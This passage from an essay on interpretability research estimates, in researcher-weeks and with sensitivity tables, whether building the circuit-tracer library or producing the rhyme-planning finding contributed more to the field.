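Ma and Rui (2026) were more cautious in *Where's the Plan*. In three model families, they could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and more clearly in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often settle on a rhyme early but seldom shape the rest of the line to fit it.

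*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis* (2026) and Jacopin studied small models. Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the finding applies rather than a refutation, which seems right because the original claim was about a much larger model.

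Other researchers had come close to the finding before March 2025. In 2023, Pal and colleagues predicted a model's later words from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen don't count this as planning, because a model can hold information it never uses, and they credit Anthropic with the first causal evidence. Maar's team wrote in its grant application that it had already used steering to make models rhyme with a chosen sound. It is unclear whether that work came before Anthropic's paper, but it shows that a small group could do the experiment.

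### The inputs

The formula is again $V = n \times s \times D - C$. For the finding, $n$ is the number of follow-on projects a year and $s$ is how much more each one is worth to the field than what the same people would have done otherwise.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library: projects a year | 5 | 20 | 60 | Low is the number found; the others are assumptions |
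| Library: weeks saved per project | 1 | 4 | 8 | Assumption |
| Library: delay | 1 month | 4 months | 12 months | Assumption, starting from EleutherAI's release |
| Finding: follow-on projects a year | 4 | 8 | 20 | Low is the number found; the others are assumptions |
| Finding: weeks gained per project | 1 | 4 | 8 | Assumption |
| Finding: delay | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months | Assumption, starting from the paper by Maar and colleagues |

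The central values assume that the search found a quarter of the projects that used the library and half of those that built on the finding. Papers usually cite a finding they build on, but often don't cite the software they use.

Four weeks is a guess at how long a capable group would have needed to write its own code from the published algorithm and get suitable transcoders. There is no comparable evidence for what the finding added to each follow-on project, so the finding gets the same range as the library to keep a pure guess from deciding the result.

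The central estimate of the delay without the library is four months, which allows two for EleutherAI's version to appear and two more for someone to add a web page and ready-made transcoders. The delay could have been longer because, according to Lin, Anthropic spent a lot of time helping other groups implement the method.

The paper by Maar and colleagues came ten months after Anthropic's finding. Suppose the finding saved them six months of working out what to test, but they or someone else would have started four months sooner if the question had still been open. Without Anthropic's work, the finding would then have come 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 months later.

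The time estimates are also assumptions. Building the library takes 30 researcher-weeks, with ten from each of the two fellows and ten from their mentors and the Neuronpedia team combined. Upkeep takes 12 researcher-weeks a year, counted only until the substitute arrives, because the maintainers could have stopped then. The planning study takes ten researcher-weeks, because it was one of about ten case studies in a large paper. Neither project's estimate includes the time spent developing the method.

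### The result

| Researcher-weeks | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library before costs | 5 × 1 × 1/12 = 0.4 | 20 × 4 × 1/3 = 27 | 60 × 8 × 1 = 480 |
| Building it | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Upkeep | −1 | −4 | −12 |
| **Library, net** | **−31** | **−7** | **438** |
| Finding before costs | 4 × 1 × 1/4 = 1 | 8 × 4 × 1 = 32 | 20 × 8 × 2 = 320 |
| Doing the study | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Finding, net** | **−9** | **22** | **310** |

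With the central values, the finding comes out about 29 researcher-weeks ahead of the library, mostly because it took less work to produce. This result is weak because the ranges overlap almost completely. The low and high columns are also more extreme than they look, since all three inputs would have to be low, or all three high, at once.

Changing one input at a time, with everything else at its central value, shows which of them matter:

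| Input changed | Library's lead at the low value | Library's lead at the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Library: projects a year | −49 | **+24** |
| Library: weeks saved per project | −49 | −3 |
| Library: delay | −46 | **+16** |
| Finding: follow-on projects a year | −13 | −77 |
| Finding: weeks gained per project | −5 | −61 |
| Finding: delay | −5 | −61 |

Only a change in the number of projects that use the library or in the library's delay can reverse the order by itself. Lower building costs could not, because even a library that cost nothing to build would only equal the finding.

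The library breaks even with the finding when

$$80D - 30 - 12D = 32 - 10$$

which gives a delay of about nine months. If nobody would have released a good substitute for longer than that, the library was worth more. The break-even point depends on how soon someone else would have made the finding. It falls to about five months if the finding's own delay was only three months, and rises to about 15 months if it was two years.

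### Two things the calculation leaves out

The library may have stayed better than its rivals after they appeared. Suppose people use it for two years in total, which is plausible because Neuronpedia has since added newer tools for explaining activations. If circuit-tracer saves each project one week compared with the best rival, that adds 33 researcher-weeks over the remaining 20 months. Continued upkeep uses 20 researcher-weeks, so the library's net value rises from −7 to 6. If it saves each project a week and a half, its net value matches the finding's.

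The most serious gap in the estimate is probably that nobody seems to have measured how long the same project takes with circuit-tracer and with Attribute. A few researchers could measure this in a month.

The calculation also ignores casual use. If each of the 7,000 graphs saved someone ten minutes, the total would be 29 researcher-weeks, which would also be enough for the library's estimate to match the finding's. That assumption is too generous, because most visitors would not have made a graph by any other means. The estimate for the finding also leaves out the many people who learned something from reading about the rabbit poem.

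### Counting the method as well

Circuit-tracer implements Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm and could not exist without it. Anthropic also used the algorithm to make the planning finding, but without it, other people might still have reached the same result later, using steering or probes.

Suppose nobody else would have published an equally good method for another year. The library's users would then have waited 16 months instead of four, and lost 107 researcher-weeks instead of 27. The extra 80 researcher-weeks should be credited to the method. Someone who credits all 107 to the library will conclude that, before costs, it was worth more than three times as much as the finding, even though most of that value comes from work the library's developers didn't do.

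The 80 weeks should affect the comparison only if one option keeps the method private. A team that makes the finding and keeps its method private gives the field 32 researcher-weeks, while a team that publishes the method and a library gives it 107. But Anthropic published the method together with the finding, which let EleutherAI and Goodfire write their own code. Both options then include the 80 weeks, so the comparison is again 27 researcher-weeks for the library against 32 for the finding.

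The three values can't be added together either, because the method's but-for value of 139 weeks already includes the other two. Without the method, the field would have lost the library's 107 weeks and the finding's 32. A Shapley division would avoid this double counting by splitting the credit. The library and the finding also overlap, because Hanna and Ameisen's paper and Jacopin's are on both lists. The finding gave people a reason to use the library, which helped to show where the finding holds.

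### What to find out before choosing

A researcher deciding between two such projects should first ask whether anyone else is about to release the same tool, since the answer could change which project is more valuable and takes little effort to get. A researcher who messaged half a dozen interpretability groups in spring 2025 might have learned that EleutherAI and Goodfire were planning their own versions. They could then have offered to help with one of those, or built a part that nobody else was working on, such as the web page or transcoders for larger models.

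The next questions for those groups are which projects they would start within a year if the tool existed, and how they would manage without it. Spending a few days having a coding agent draft the tool is also worthwhile. If the draft works, most users could make their own, so the saving per project is small.

The researcher should check whether a simpler method would lead to the same finding. If a student could do the experiment with $600 of computing time, somebody may do it soon, unless nobody else has thought of the question.
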